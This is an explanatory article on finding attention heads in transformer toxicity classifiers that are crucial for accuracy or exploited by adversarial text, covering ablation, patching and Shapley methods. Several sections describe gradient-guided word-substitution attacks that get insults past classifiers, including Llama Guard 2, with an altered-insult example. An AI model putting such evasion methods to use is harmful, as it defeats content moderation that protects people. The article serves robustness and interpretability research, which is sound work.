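# Attention heads that a transformer classifier needs and attention heads that attackers exploit

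## What are crucial heads and vulnerable heads?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language software. It contains many attention heads, small units that work in parallel and move information between the words of a text. A head in a transformer that classifies text is *crucial* if switching it off makes the classifier clearly worse on ordinary inputs, and *vulnerable* if switching it off makes the classifier better on inputs that an attacker has altered to fool it. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (Furniturewala and Zubiaga, 2025) used these terms for classifiers that detect abusive comments.

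In one example of such an attack, the classifier correctly labels "Your observations are consistent with those of most imbeciles" as toxic, but labels it non-toxic when "terms" replaces "observations". The insult is still there, and a human moderator would remove both versions. A small change can also cause the opposite error. The classifier accepted a complaint about absurdities in the immigration system of "the USA", but flagged it as toxic when "the USA" was changed to "the us".

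Some heads presumably help the altered insult get past the classifier. If the classifier also relies on those heads to catch ordinary insults, its operator cannot simply switch them off.

### What one head computes

A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adds a few special markers. It then looks up an embedding for each token, which is a vector (a list of numbers). These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has a set of attention heads followed by a small feed-forward network that works on each token's vector separately. Only the heads carry information from one token to another, so "imbeciles" can affect how the model represents "your" only through a head.

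*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, gives the computation as

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold these vectors, one row per token. A query works roughly like a search term and a key like an index entry. The product $QK^{\top}$ holds a score for every pair of tokens, which is high when one token's query points the same way as the other's key.

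Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of a key, keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. The softmax then turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) explains that without the division, gradients can vanish in the softmax. Multiplying the weights by $V$ gives each token a weighted average of the values. If the row for "your" puts 0.7 on "imbeciles" and 0.3 on "consistent", the head's output at "your" is 0.7 times the value for "imbeciles" plus 0.3 times the value for "consistent".

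Researchers call the table of weights the head's attention pattern. This pattern determines where the information comes from. Because the values determine what the head passes along, its output can change even when its pattern doesn't.

Every layer runs several heads side by side. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, write the joint result as a sum, with a switch on each head:

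$$\mathrm{MHAtt}(x)=\sum_{h}\xi_h\,\mathrm{Att}_h(x),\qquad \xi_h\in\{0,1\}$$

$\mathrm{Att}_h(x)$ is the output of head $h$ after a final learned matrix projects it back to full width. Every $\xi_h$ is normally 1, and setting one to 0 removes only that head.

The layer adds this sum to the vector that each token already had. Interpretability researchers call the running total the residual stream. *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) describes all components as reading from the stream and writing to it in turn. Researchers can therefore study a single head by removing it, because this deletes one term from a sum and the model still produces an answer. However, every later layer then reads a slightly different vector, so the change in the answer also includes the effects of whatever those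 layers do differently.

This kind of intervention is called ablation. Researchers may replace the head's output with zeros, an average, or its output on another input. Furniturewala and Zubiaga used zeros.

### From 144 heads to one label

Most of the evidence on toxicity classifiers concerns BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and RoBERTa, a variant with the same layout that was trained for longer. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) examines the common base size of BERT, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in all, and about 110 million parameters. The model's token vectors have 768 numbers and each head works with a twelfth of that, so $d_k$ is 64 and the scores are divided by 8. In the toxicity study's notation, L9H5 is head 5 in layer 9, with layers and heads both counted from zero.

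BERT first learns to predict hidden words in unlabelled text. Developers then turn it into a classifier by training it further on labelled examples, in this case comments that people have marked as toxic or not. Every input begins with a special marker, and a small output layer converts the marker's vector from BERT's last layer into a probability $p$ that the comment is toxic. The comment is labelled toxic if $p$ is above a threshold, usually 0.5. The 144 heads can affect the prediction only through the marker's final vector.

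Accuracy counts how often the label is right. Cross-entropy loss is a finer measure, because it also registers how confident the classifier was:

$$\mathrm{Loss}=-\left[\,y\log p+(1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

The true label $y$ is 1 for toxic and 0 for non-toxic, so one of the two terms is zero for any given comment. A lower loss is better, and for a toxic comment the loss is about 0.11 when $p$ is 0.9 and about 2.30 when $p$ is 0.1.

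### How an attacker finds the word to change

An adversarial example is a slightly altered input that the classifier now gets wrong. García-Carrasco and colleagues define it formally for a classifier $f$ and an input $x$ that it labels correctly, $f(x)=y$. An altered input $x'$ is adversarial if $\rho(x,x')<\epsilon$ while $f(x')\neq y$, where $\rho$ measures the distance between the two inputs and $\epsilon$ is the largest distance allowed. This definition does not require $x'$ to keep the meaning of $x$. For text, attackers usually use the distance between vectors to approximate the difference in meaning, which is only as reliable as the vectors are. For example, replacing "observations" with "terms" in an insult may leave it insulting, but the two words are not close synonyms.

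The efficient way to find such inputs is to use the gradient of the loss, which gives, for each number in the input, the rate at which the loss would rise if that number increased slightly. With an image, the attacker can use the gradient directly to change each pixel by an amount too small to see. Text does not allow such small changes, because there is no word a hundredth of the way from "observations" to "terms". According to *BERT-ATTACK* (2020), earlier attacks on text altered characters by rule, swapped in synonyms, or tried nearby words until one worked.

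Gradient-guided word substitution avoids the problem by working on the embeddings, which are continuous. In the version by García-Carrasco and colleagues, the program starts from a sentence that the model handles correctly. It repeatedly finds the real words closest to the current vectors, computes the gradient at those words, and moves the vectors a step in the direction that makes an error more likely. Finally, it converts the vectors back into words. The user can apply a mask to choose which words may change. Waghela, Sen and Rakshit (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Text Attacks on BERT Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, also cap the total size of the change and require the new text to stay similar in meaning to the old. Furniturewala and Zubiaga used this attack, with a second BERT model to help choose the substitutes.

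An attacker needs the model's weights to compute a gradient, and not every attacker has them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and can at most query it and see its outputs. Gray-box attacks lie in between. For example, the attacker might know the architecture but not the parameters.

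The toxicity study uses a white-box attack. Someone trying to get a comment past a commercial platform more often has only black-box access, so the study's setting is a harsh one. NIST gives the usual reason for studying white-box attacks, which is to test a system against the worst case.

### The two definitions

With a loss and two sets of inputs, both terms reduce to the sign of a difference. For a head $h$,

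$$\Delta_{\text{clean}}(h)=\mathrm{Loss}_{\text{clean}}(h\text{ ablated})-\mathrm{Loss}_{\text{clean}}(\text{intact})$$

and $\Delta_{\text{adv}}(h)$ is the same difference on adversarial examples. A head is crucial if $\Delta_{\text{clean}}$ is clearly positive, or if accuracy on clean inputs clearly falls. It is vulnerable if $\Delta_{\text{adv}}$ is negative.

Suppose the intact classifier gives the altered insult $p=0.2$, for a loss of 1.61. Ablating one head raises $p$ to 0.6 and lowers the loss to 0.51. The loss change is −1.10, so the head counts as vulnerable on this input, and the classifier labels the comment toxic again. If $p$ rose only to 0.4, the loss change would still be negative, at −0.69, but the classifier would still miss the insult. A head can therefore count as vulnerable by its loss change even if ablating it brings no recovery, meaning no rise in accuracy on adversarial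 examples.

Because the two differences use different inputs, neither settles the other, and four combinations are possible.

| | Loss on clean inputs when ablated | Loss on adversarial examples when ablated | Candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Crucial only** | clearly rises | does not fall | L0H4 in a toxicity classifier, as Furniturewala and Zubiaga first reported |
| **Vulnerable only** | rises little or not at all | falls | L0H2 and L1H3, from the same report |
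| **Both** | clearly rises | falls | L9H5 in a BERT toxicity classifier, in the revised version of their study |
| **Neither** | rises little or not at all | does not fall | probably most heads |

An older example for the "both" row comes from García-Carrasco and colleagues, whose workflow the toxicity study follows. They had GPT-2 Small, another model with 144 heads, predict the third letter of an acronym, such as the O after "CE" for Chief Executive Officer. By swapping in outputs from other prompts, they found that head 10.10 (layer 10, head 10) was among the three that mattered most for the task. On adversarial examples whose right answer was A or S, the same head contributed more than any other to the error, mostly by pushing the prediction towards Q. This example does not fit the definitions exactly, because for the adversarial examples the researchers measured how far each head's output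 pointed towards the wrong letter but did not ablate the head to see whether the error went away.

The "neither" row also depends on an inference. Michel and colleagues removed heads one at a time from a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and found that most removals had little effect on accuracy. This shows that most heads are not crucial, but the study did not test adversarial examples, so those heads could still be vulnerable.

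They also found heads that hurt performance on ordinary inputs. In the encoder of a translation model, removing a head made a statistically significant difference for only 8 of 96 heads, and for half of those 8, the translations improved. Kovaleva and colleagues saw something similar in BERT when they disabled single heads by making them attend equally to every token. On each task they tried, at least one head improved the score when disabled. The best gain ranged from 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points across tasks.

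Removing a head that adds a little error on every input lowers the loss on adversarial examples as well as clean ones, so the head counts as vulnerable under this definition even though the attacker made no special use of it. A negative $\Delta_{\text{adv}}$ is much stronger evidence that the attacker exploited a head when $\Delta_{\text{clean}}$ for the same head is zero or positive.

The two definitions also use different thresholds. Furniturewala and Zubiaga call a head crucial if removing it "drastically decreases" performance, but vulnerable if removing it reduces the loss even slightly. Among 144 heads, some will show a small reduction by chance, so the size of the change matters as much as its sign. Both labels also depend on the model and the data, so L9H5 may be vulnerable in one classifier and have no effect in another. Whether a head is vulnerable also depends on the attack that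 produced the examples.

### Two looser meanings of "vulnerable"

The attacks described above change only the input text and leave the model's weights as the developers set them. A vulnerable head is one whose output happens to push the altered text towards the wrong label. The word "vulnerable" could also be misread to mean that the attacker has changed the head's weights, which NIST lists among an attacker's possible capabilities under the name "model control".

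A head whose attention pattern changes under attack is easily mistaken for a vulnerable head. Attention patterns are easy to plot, and many researchers have looked for problems in them. Some of this work studies backdoors, which are weaknesses planted in training that let a chosen trigger force a chosen output. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) counts BERT heads whose focus drifts, and *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reports that triggers give certain heads unusually consistent patterns. Other attacks target the pattern directly. The attack in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) searches for inputs that push the last layer's attention as far as possible from its normal pattern. Changes in that layer are weak evidence about which heads cause the error,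 because the attack is designed to produce them.

A head's attention pattern may change without harming the classifier's predictions. Kadem and Zheng review experiments in which drastically different attention patterns gave identical predictions, and others in which removing the most heavily attended tokens often made little difference. They conclude that a pattern can suggest what a head does, but only an intervention can confirm it.

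In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) built an example where judging heads by how much their attention moves would pick out the wrong one. They trained a tiny two-head transformer on a task that requires spotting a repeated token. It reached perfect accuracy, and removing either head did not lower accuracy on clean inputs. They then attacked it by shifting the input vectors slightly. Under the largest shifts, one head changed its main attention target at 18.3% of positions and the other at 5.0%.

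Under attack, the model stayed at 100% accuracy with only the head whose attention moved more, and fell to 90% with only the steadier head. The task needs attention that follows the content of the input, and the steadier head was steady because it was doing little. Over 20 training runs, a pruning rule that favoured the more responsive head averaged 84.5% accuracy under the strongest attack, against 78.5% for a rule based on gradients. The model has 1,218 parameters, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the advantage carries over to the heads of real language models. Still, this counterexample shows that a vulnerable head cannot be defined simply as one whose attention moves under attack.

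## How is the effect of one head measured?

Most measurements replace a head's output with something else and record how far the loss moves. For a head $h$, a set of inputs $D$ and a replacement output $r$, the loss change is

$$\Delta_D(h,r)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\Big[\mathrm{Loss}(x,y;\,h\leftarrow r)-\mathrm{Loss}(x,y)\Big]$$

The result depends on $r$, and two reasonable choices of $r$ can produce different lists of crucial and vulnerable heads.

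### Zeros, averages and borrowed outputs

Zero ablation sets $r$ to a vector of zeros. Michel and colleagues measured BERT's heads this way, and Furniturewala and Zubiaga did the same in their toxicity classifiers. The method takes one pass over the test set per head, so 144 passes for a model the size of BERT-base.

Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over a dataset, so the head's contribution no longer depends on the input. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) uses the name for a different method, which forces a head to spread its attention evenly over all the tokens available to it. Kovaleva and colleagues disabled heads in BERT this way. A head with even attention still passes on an average of the current text's values, so its output can still carry some information about "imbeciles".

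Resample ablation borrows the head's output on a different input, usually one drawn at random.

A toy classifier shows how much the choice matters. It adds three numbers to get a score $z$ and converts the score to a probability that a comment is toxic with $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Half the comments are toxic. Head A adds 3 for every comment. Head B adds 1 for a toxic comment and subtracts 1 for a non-toxic one. The rest of the model always subtracts 3. Toxic comments then score +1 and non-toxic ones −1, so the classifier labels every comment correctly, with a loss of 0.31.

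Zeroing head A drops the scores to −2 and −4, so the classifier labels everything non-toxic and the average loss rises by 0.76. Zeroing head B makes every score 0, and the average loss rises by 0.38. By this measure, A matters twice as much as B. Mean ablation reverses the ranking. A always outputs 3, so replacing its output with the average changes nothing. B's average output is 0, so the loss still rises by 0.38.

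An attacker now alters the non-toxic comments. This changes their scores only through head B, which adds 1 instead of subtracting 1. Each comment then scores +1, the classifier flags it, and the loss is 1.31.

| Replacement | Head A, clean | Head B, clean | Head A, attacked | Head B, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | +0.76 | +0.38 | −1.19 | −0.62 |
| Average over clean comments | 0 | +0.38 | 0 | −0.62 |
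| Output on a random clean comment | 0 | +0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |

Zero ablation ranks head A as both the most crucial and the most vulnerable head, even though A's output is identical on every comment. Removing A lowers all scores, which happens to fix any comment that the classifier wrongly flagged. If the attacker had instead disguised insults as harmless comments, zeroing A would have made the errors worse. Zero ablation can therefore make a head look vulnerable when the attacker never used it, if most of the attacked examples err in the same direction.

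The zero figures are still right for an operator who plans to switch A off with zeros, because they measure the effect of doing that. But they are a poor guide to which head the attacker exploited. The average or the borrowed output is better for identifying that head, because both leave a constant contribution in place.

### Zeros push the model into unfamiliar states

García-Carrasco and colleagues reject zero ablation for a more general reason. The head never output zeros during training, so the later layers receive vectors unlike any they learned to process, and their response may be poor evidence of what the head does. They object to adding random noise for the same reason. Replacing the head's output with its output from another prompt at least keeps it within the head's normal range.

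Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, traced one way in which this goes wrong. Before a transformer turns its final vector into scores, it divides the vector by a number proportional to its length, a step called layer normalisation. Removing a head usually shortens the vector. The model then divides by a smaller number, and everything that the other components wrote gets louder. If $S$ is the divisor before the ablation and $S'$ the divisor after it, the score of the correct next word (its logit) changes by

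$$\Delta\mathrm{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\mathrm{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

$\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is the change in what the head itself adds to that score. Suppose the logit is 12 and the head adds 0.5 of that. If $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit falls by only 0.27, about half of what the head contributed. If the ratio is 1.05, the logit rises by 0.075, so a helpful head looks slightly harmful.

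Rushing and Nanda saw this in Pythia-160M, a small language model. They measured the ratio for one last-layer head on the 2% of tokens where it contributed most. It was above 1 on 91% of those tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zeroing another head in the same layer sometimes raised the correct word's logit, even though the head had been supporting that word. They advise avoiding zero ablation or freezing the divisor during the ablation. This matters especially for vulnerable heads, because the evidence that a head is vulnerable is that removing it improves results, and rescaling alone can produce an improvement.

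Resampling a head's output from a single other prompt is not enough, because the result can depend heavily on which prompt is used. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found this in *The Hydra Effect*, where they used outputs from 15 other prompts for each ablation. Also, although the borrowed output is normal for the head, real text might never produce it in combination with the rest of the current input.

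A borrowed output can also do more than remove information. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale. They pair a true statement with a false one and set a component's output to

$$a(\lambda)=m-\frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of its outputs on the two statements and $\Delta$ is the difference between them. At $\lambda=1$ the component is untouched, at 0 it carries no information about which statement it is reading, and at −1 it carries the opposite answer. Zeros and averages land somewhere on this scale, at a place that the data determine and the experimenter usually doesn't check. In the toy classifier, a borrowed output leaves head B untouched half the time and inverts it the other half, which is why its clean loss change is 0.50 and not 0.38.

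### Putting the original output back

With an adversarial example, the researcher usually has the original text as well. This allows a more direct test: run the attacked text, but give one head the output it had on the original. Interpretability researchers call this activation patching. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, score the result as

$$\mathrm{Restore}=\frac{\hat y(\text{patched})-\hat y(\text{corrupted})}{\hat y(\text{clean})-\hat y(\text{corrupted})}$$

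where $\hat y$ is the model's numerical prediction. A score of 1 means that the patch undid the damage completely, 0 means it had no effect, and a negative score means it made things worse.

Removing heads and restoring them can identify different heads as the most important. TabPFN is a transformer that makes predictions from tables, with three heads in each of 18 layers. On a simple arithmetic task, Gupta and colleagues compared the heads in one of the three positions across all the layers. Removing the head did the most damage in layer 0, while restoring its clean output helped most in layer 6. On a harder task, restoring one head in layer 17 moved the prediction 25.5% of the gap in the wrong direction, because by that depth the corrupted run had diverged so far that a clean output was no longer compatible with the rest of the run.

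They also restored the whole residual stream at each layer in turn and recovered about 100% every time. This is nearly guaranteed because every later layer then computes from clean vectors, so the result doesn't show where the damage arose. Restoring single heads has a milder version of the same problem. A late head may only pass on an error from an earlier one, and restoring the late head will still repair the answer.

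Shen, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Robustness of Transformer-based Large Language Models with Dynamic Attention*, collected attacked texts that had all fooled a classifier, so its accuracy on them was 0%. They ran each text again with every attention pattern in every layer copied from its original version, while the values still came from the attacked words.

| How the developers adapted the model | TextBugger | TextFooler | PWWS |
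|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (all weights) | 87% | 91% | 87% |
| Prefix-tuning (extra vectors in each layer) | 83% | 81% | 76% |
| Prompt-tuning (extra vectors before the input) | 94% | 96% | 100% |

The three columns show published attacks. TextFooler and PWWS swap in synonyms, and TextBugger also misspells words. Each figure is the share of attacked texts that the model now labels correctly. Shen and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples work by misdirecting attention.

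The test shows that disturbed patterns contribute to the errors, but starting from 0% accuracy can make the repair look more effective than it is. Shen and colleagues also trained two models on the same data and tried one model's adversarial texts on the other. The second model misclassified only 26% to 58% of them, so it classified 42% to 74% correctly without any repair. Many of these texts evidently lie close to the boundary between the labels, so a fairly small change in any helpful direction may be enough to correct the classification.

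The test also covers only texts whose tokens match the original's one to one. A misspelling often splits a word into several tokens, which makes the two patterns different sizes. Because Shen and colleagues replaced all the patterns at once, their result does not identify any particular head as vulnerable.

### Estimates that leave every head in place

Ablating 144 heads one by one is affordable, but larger models have thousands. Michel and colleagues therefore estimated importance from a gradient. They treat the on-off switch $\xi_h$ of each head as if it were a dial and ask how steeply the loss responds to it:

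$$I_h=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\mathrm{Att}_h(x)^{\top}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \mathrm{Att}_h(x)}\right|$$

$\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the loss on input $x$, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is an average over inputs. One forward and one backward pass through the model give the score of every head.

The score uses the slope at full strength to estimate the effect of turning the head off, so it is inaccurate when the loss doesn't change linearly with the head's strength. In the toy classifier, the score is 0.81 for head A and 0.27 for head B. On a toxic comment, the slope for head A predicts that the loss will rise by 0.81, but it actually rises by 1.81. The score also has the same bias as zero ablation, because reducing the head's strength moves its output towards zero.

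Michel and colleagues take the absolute value of a head's effect on each input so that inputs where the head helps do not cancel inputs where it hurts. This suits their goal of finding heads that do nothing. However, the score cannot distinguish a crucial head from a vulnerable one, because a head that hurts badly scores as high as one that helps. Finding vulnerable heads would require keeping the sign and averaging over attacked inputs.

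Logit attribution takes a different shortcut. A language model multiplies its final vector by a matrix $W_U$, the unembedding, which has one column for each word in the vocabulary. Because the final vector is a sum of what all the components wrote, each logit is a sum as well, and the share of head $h$ in the logit of word $k$ is

$$\mathrm{attr}_k(h)=W_U[k]\cdot \mathrm{Att}_h(x)$$

This method treats layer normalisation as a fixed scaling. In a toxicity classifier, the output layer's weights would replace $W_U$. A head that contributes negatively to the correct answer's score pushes the model towards an error.

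The formula measures only a head's direct effect, which is what the head writes directly into the answer. Ablation measures the total effect, which includes everything later components do with the head's output. A head that writes at some other token, for a later head to read, has no direct effect. In the 7-billion-parameter model that McGrath and colleagues studied, ablating early layers had large total effects although they had almost no direct effect. The heads Furniturewala and Zubiaga first singled out, L0H4, L0H2 and L1H3, are all in the first two layers, where logit attribution is least informative.

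Logit attribution also counts a head's full output, even though the next layer may partly cancel it. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In 5 of 7 families of language models, each layer partly reversed what the previous one had added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (0 would mean unrelated directions, −1 exact opposites). GPT-2 was one of the two families without this pattern, and BERT was not among the seven.

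### How many heads can go

In 2019 two groups used such measurements to study how many heads a trained model needs. Michel and colleagues sorted heads by $I_h$ and removed the lowest-scoring tenth at each step. They could remove 20% of the heads from a translation model and 40% from the BERT model in their single-head tests without noticeable harm. They could remove up to 60% from a BERT model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, which is the nearest of their tasks to toxicity detection. Performance dropped sharply when they removed more. They also reduced single layers of BERT to their one best head. Accuracy fell by just under one percentage point in the worst case, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

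In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) studied translation models with 48 heads in the encoder, the part that reads the source sentence. They put a learned gate on each head and trained the model further with a penalty for every open gate. On one English–Russian dataset, closing 38 gates lowered BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, by 0.15 points from about 30. On an easier dataset of film subtitles, closing 44 lowered it by 0.25 points. The last heads to be closed had recognisable functions, such as attending to the neighbouring word or linking a verb to its subject.

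The 38 heads may have been useful before they were removed, because the encoder kept learning while the gates closed. Voita and colleagues saw functions move between heads, and those that had tracked neighbouring words began to track grammar as well. Their figures therefore show how few heads a model needs after it has adapted. Michel and colleagues did no retraining, so their experiments are closer to what happens when an operator switches heads off in a finished classifier.

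Later theory suggests where the spare heads come from. In a simplified mathematical model of attention, *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) reports that the number of removable heads is close to the number of heads minus the number of features to detect, so with 16 heads and 5 features, about 11 heads would be removable. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) relates safe pruning to the combined length of the heads' keys, and cites work in which a head's effect depends on its context. Michel and colleagues had called most heads redundant only "given the rest of the model", and later research on what happens after an ablation has made that qualification much more important.

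### Self-repair

When a researcher removes a component, later ones often change their output and partly compensate for the loss. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect. They gave a language model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated whole attention layers. A later attention layer often contributed more to the answer, and some late feed-forward layers that had been reducing the answer's logit reduced it less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model had been trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of the network during training and that had earlier been proposed as the cause of such compensation.

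Rushing and Nanda found the same thing for single heads, and defined the amount of repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head was adding 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components repaired 0.3. Repair was rarely complete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it overshot, and the model did better without the head. They estimated that layer normalisation alone repaired very roughly 30% of a typical head's direct effect. They also suggested that self-repair may explain why Michel and colleagues could remove single heads with so little loss in performance.

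The clearest case is a small task in which GPT-2 Small should continue "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that three heads do most of the copying of the right name. Removing all three lowers the margin between the right and the wrong name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

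Single ablation therefore undervalues both groups. Gong and colleagues prove that no score computed head by head on the intact model can always tell a perfectly dormant backup from a head that does nothing. They instead measure each remaining head's effect with the three main heads present and again with them removed, then rank the heads by how much their effect grows. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this ranking scored 0.94 at picking out the known backups, against 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. However, the researcher has to know the main heads beforehand.

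Ahmad and colleagues dispute that other components take over when a head is removed. A component that switches on after a failure should have a flat response until the signal drops below some level. They turned the signal of the main components down gradually in four language models and found that the response of later components was close to a straight line. Of 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those were counterweights, which oppose the main component even in the intact model. If a head adds 1.0 to the answer and a counterweight subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head lowers the answer by only 0.3, even though no other component has taken over its job. The two accounts can be partly reconciled, since a backup that looks dormant in the intact model could be a component whose straight-line response passes through zero there. They still differ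 on the role of normalisation, which explained at most 4.5% of the effect in the cases that Ahmad and colleagues checked.

For a toxicity classifier, either account means that single-head ablation can miss both crucial and vulnerable heads. If two heads can each recognise "imbeciles", one may compensate when the other is removed, so neither looks crucial. Similarly, if two heads each process the same altered word wrongly, removing one may leave the error in place, so neither looks vulnerable. Ablation can also overstate a head's effect. Removing a head can change the output of a component that counteracts it, so that the loss on adversarial examples falls by more than the head's own contribution could explain. All these studies used models that predict the next word, so the strength of self-repair in a BERT classifier is an open question.

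### Shapley values

Shapley values are an older answer to the problem of components that cover for each other. They come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Kadem and Zheng describe their usual role in machine learning, which is to divide credit for a prediction among the input features, but the same formula works for heads:

$$\phi_h=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{h\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{h\})-v(S)\big]$$

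$N$ is the set of all $n$ heads, and $v(S)$ is the model's performance when only the heads in $S$ are active. The Shapley value of head $h$ is how much performance improves when $h$ is added, averaged over all orders of adding the heads one at a time, starting from none.

Suppose two heads can each do a job alone, so that performance is 1 with either or both and 0 with neither. Removing only one changes nothing, so single ablation gives each head a score of 0. Each head is added before the other in half the possible orders and accounts for the whole improvement in those orders, so its Shapley value is 0.5. If $v$ is the negative loss on adversarial examples, a head that misleads the classifier would get a negative Shapley value, even if a second head could mislead it just as well.

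A model with 144 heads has about $2\times10^{43}$ subsets of heads, too many to evaluate, so a researcher has to estimate the Shapley value by sampling orders of the heads at random, and each order takes 144 evaluations. Most subsets also leave out a large share of the model, which takes it much further from its normal state than any single ablation. The researcher still has to decide whether an absent head outputs zeros, an average or a borrowed vector. The Shapley value may also mislead an operator who wants to switch off one head in an otherwise intact classifier. The two interchangeable heads each get 0.5, even though switching off either one alone doesn't reduce performance.

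### A four-step search for vulnerable heads

García-Carrasco and colleagues used a four-step method that combines resample ablation with logit attribution to study how GPT-2 Small predicts the third letter of an acronym.

The first step is to choose a task, a dataset and a measure of success. Researchers studying acronym prediction built acronyms from a public list of 91,000 nouns, keeping only words that the model's tokenizer encodes as a single token. They measured success as the logit of the correct letter minus the highest logit of any other capital letter, which is positive when the model is right.

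They then looked for the circuit, the small set of components that carries out the task. They swapped the third word for another noun, recorded every head's output, and inserted those outputs into the original run one head at a time. Performance fell most when they replaced the outputs of heads 10.10, 9.9 and 8.11. Further experiments suggested that these heads attend to the third word and copy its capital letter.

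For the third step, they ran their gradient-guided attack, masked so that it could change only the third word, until they had 1,000 acronyms that the model got wrong. In these acronyms, the right answer was about six times more likely to be A than in the original data, and about three times more likely to be S.

Finally, they used logit attribution to trace the errors on A and S mainly to head 10.10. On acronyms that should end in A, the other two heads of the circuit also pushed away from the right answer, but much less. They compared 10.10's output with the direction of each capital letter and found that the head pushed towards Q.

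The search finds nouns that the model handles badly. Replacing the third word can also change the correct letter, so these failures differ from attacks on a toxicity classifier, which disguise the same input. Logit attribution shows that head 10.10 wrote the wrong letter, but not whether an earlier head's output caused the error.

The method's most important limitation is that it looks for weak points only among the heads it has already found to matter for the task, so every vulnerable head it finds will be one that the task also needs. García-Carrasco and colleagues calculated the attribution of all 144 heads but analysed only the three in the circuit. The method cannot discover a head that does nothing on ordinary acronyms and causes trouble only under attack, because that head would never enter the circuit.

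## Do the two sets overlap, and why would they?

In the revised toxicity study, the BERT and RoBERTa classifiers trained on Jigsaw, a collection of human-written comments, each have one head that ranks first on both the crucial and the vulnerable lists. In the BERT and RoBERTa classifiers trained on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups, the two lists have different top heads. In Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier with 8 billion parameters and 1,024 heads, none of the ten most crucial heads is among the ten most vulnerable.

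Furniturewala and Zubiaga conclude that the Jigsaw classifiers have a single bottleneck that the attack exploits, and that the two sets in Llama Guard are "fully decoupled". The overlap in the Jigsaw classifiers is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The lack of overlap in Llama Guard is much weaker evidence of decoupling, because two unrelated lists of ten heads would usually have none in common.

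### Counting shared heads

Suppose that a model has $N$ heads and that two rankings of them are unrelated. The chance that the two top-$k$ lists share no head is

$$P(\text{none})=\prod_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{N-k-i}{N-i}$$

and the expected number of shared heads is $k^2/N$. For ten heads out of 1,024, the product begins with 1,014/1,024 and comes to 0.91.

| Heads in the model | Length of each list | Expected shared heads | Chance of sharing none |
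|---|---|---|---|
| 144 | 1 | 0.007 | 99% |
| 144 | 5 | 0.17 | 84% |
| 144 | 10 | 0.69 | 48% |
| 144 | 20 | 2.8 | 4% |
| 1,024 | 10 | 0.10 | 91% |
| 1,024 | 54 | 2.8 | 5% |

If the two rankings were unrelated, Llama Guard's top-ten lists would still share no heads about nine times in ten. Each list would need about 54 heads before an empty overlap became surprising. Short lists are much better for detecting overlap than for ruling it out, since unrelated rankings would have only a 0.4% chance of sharing two or more heads in their top tens.

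The position of the heads is somewhat better evidence of separation. Five of Llama Guard's ten most vulnerable heads are in the first two layers, and none of the ten most crucial heads are. If the twenty entries were split at random into two lists of ten, all five would be on the vulnerable list about 1.6% of the time. The evidence is a little weaker than that figure suggests, because the two-layer cutoff was chosen after seeing the data. Four of the other vulnerable heads are in layers 12 to 14, as are five of the crucial heads, so "fully decoupled" is too strong a description.

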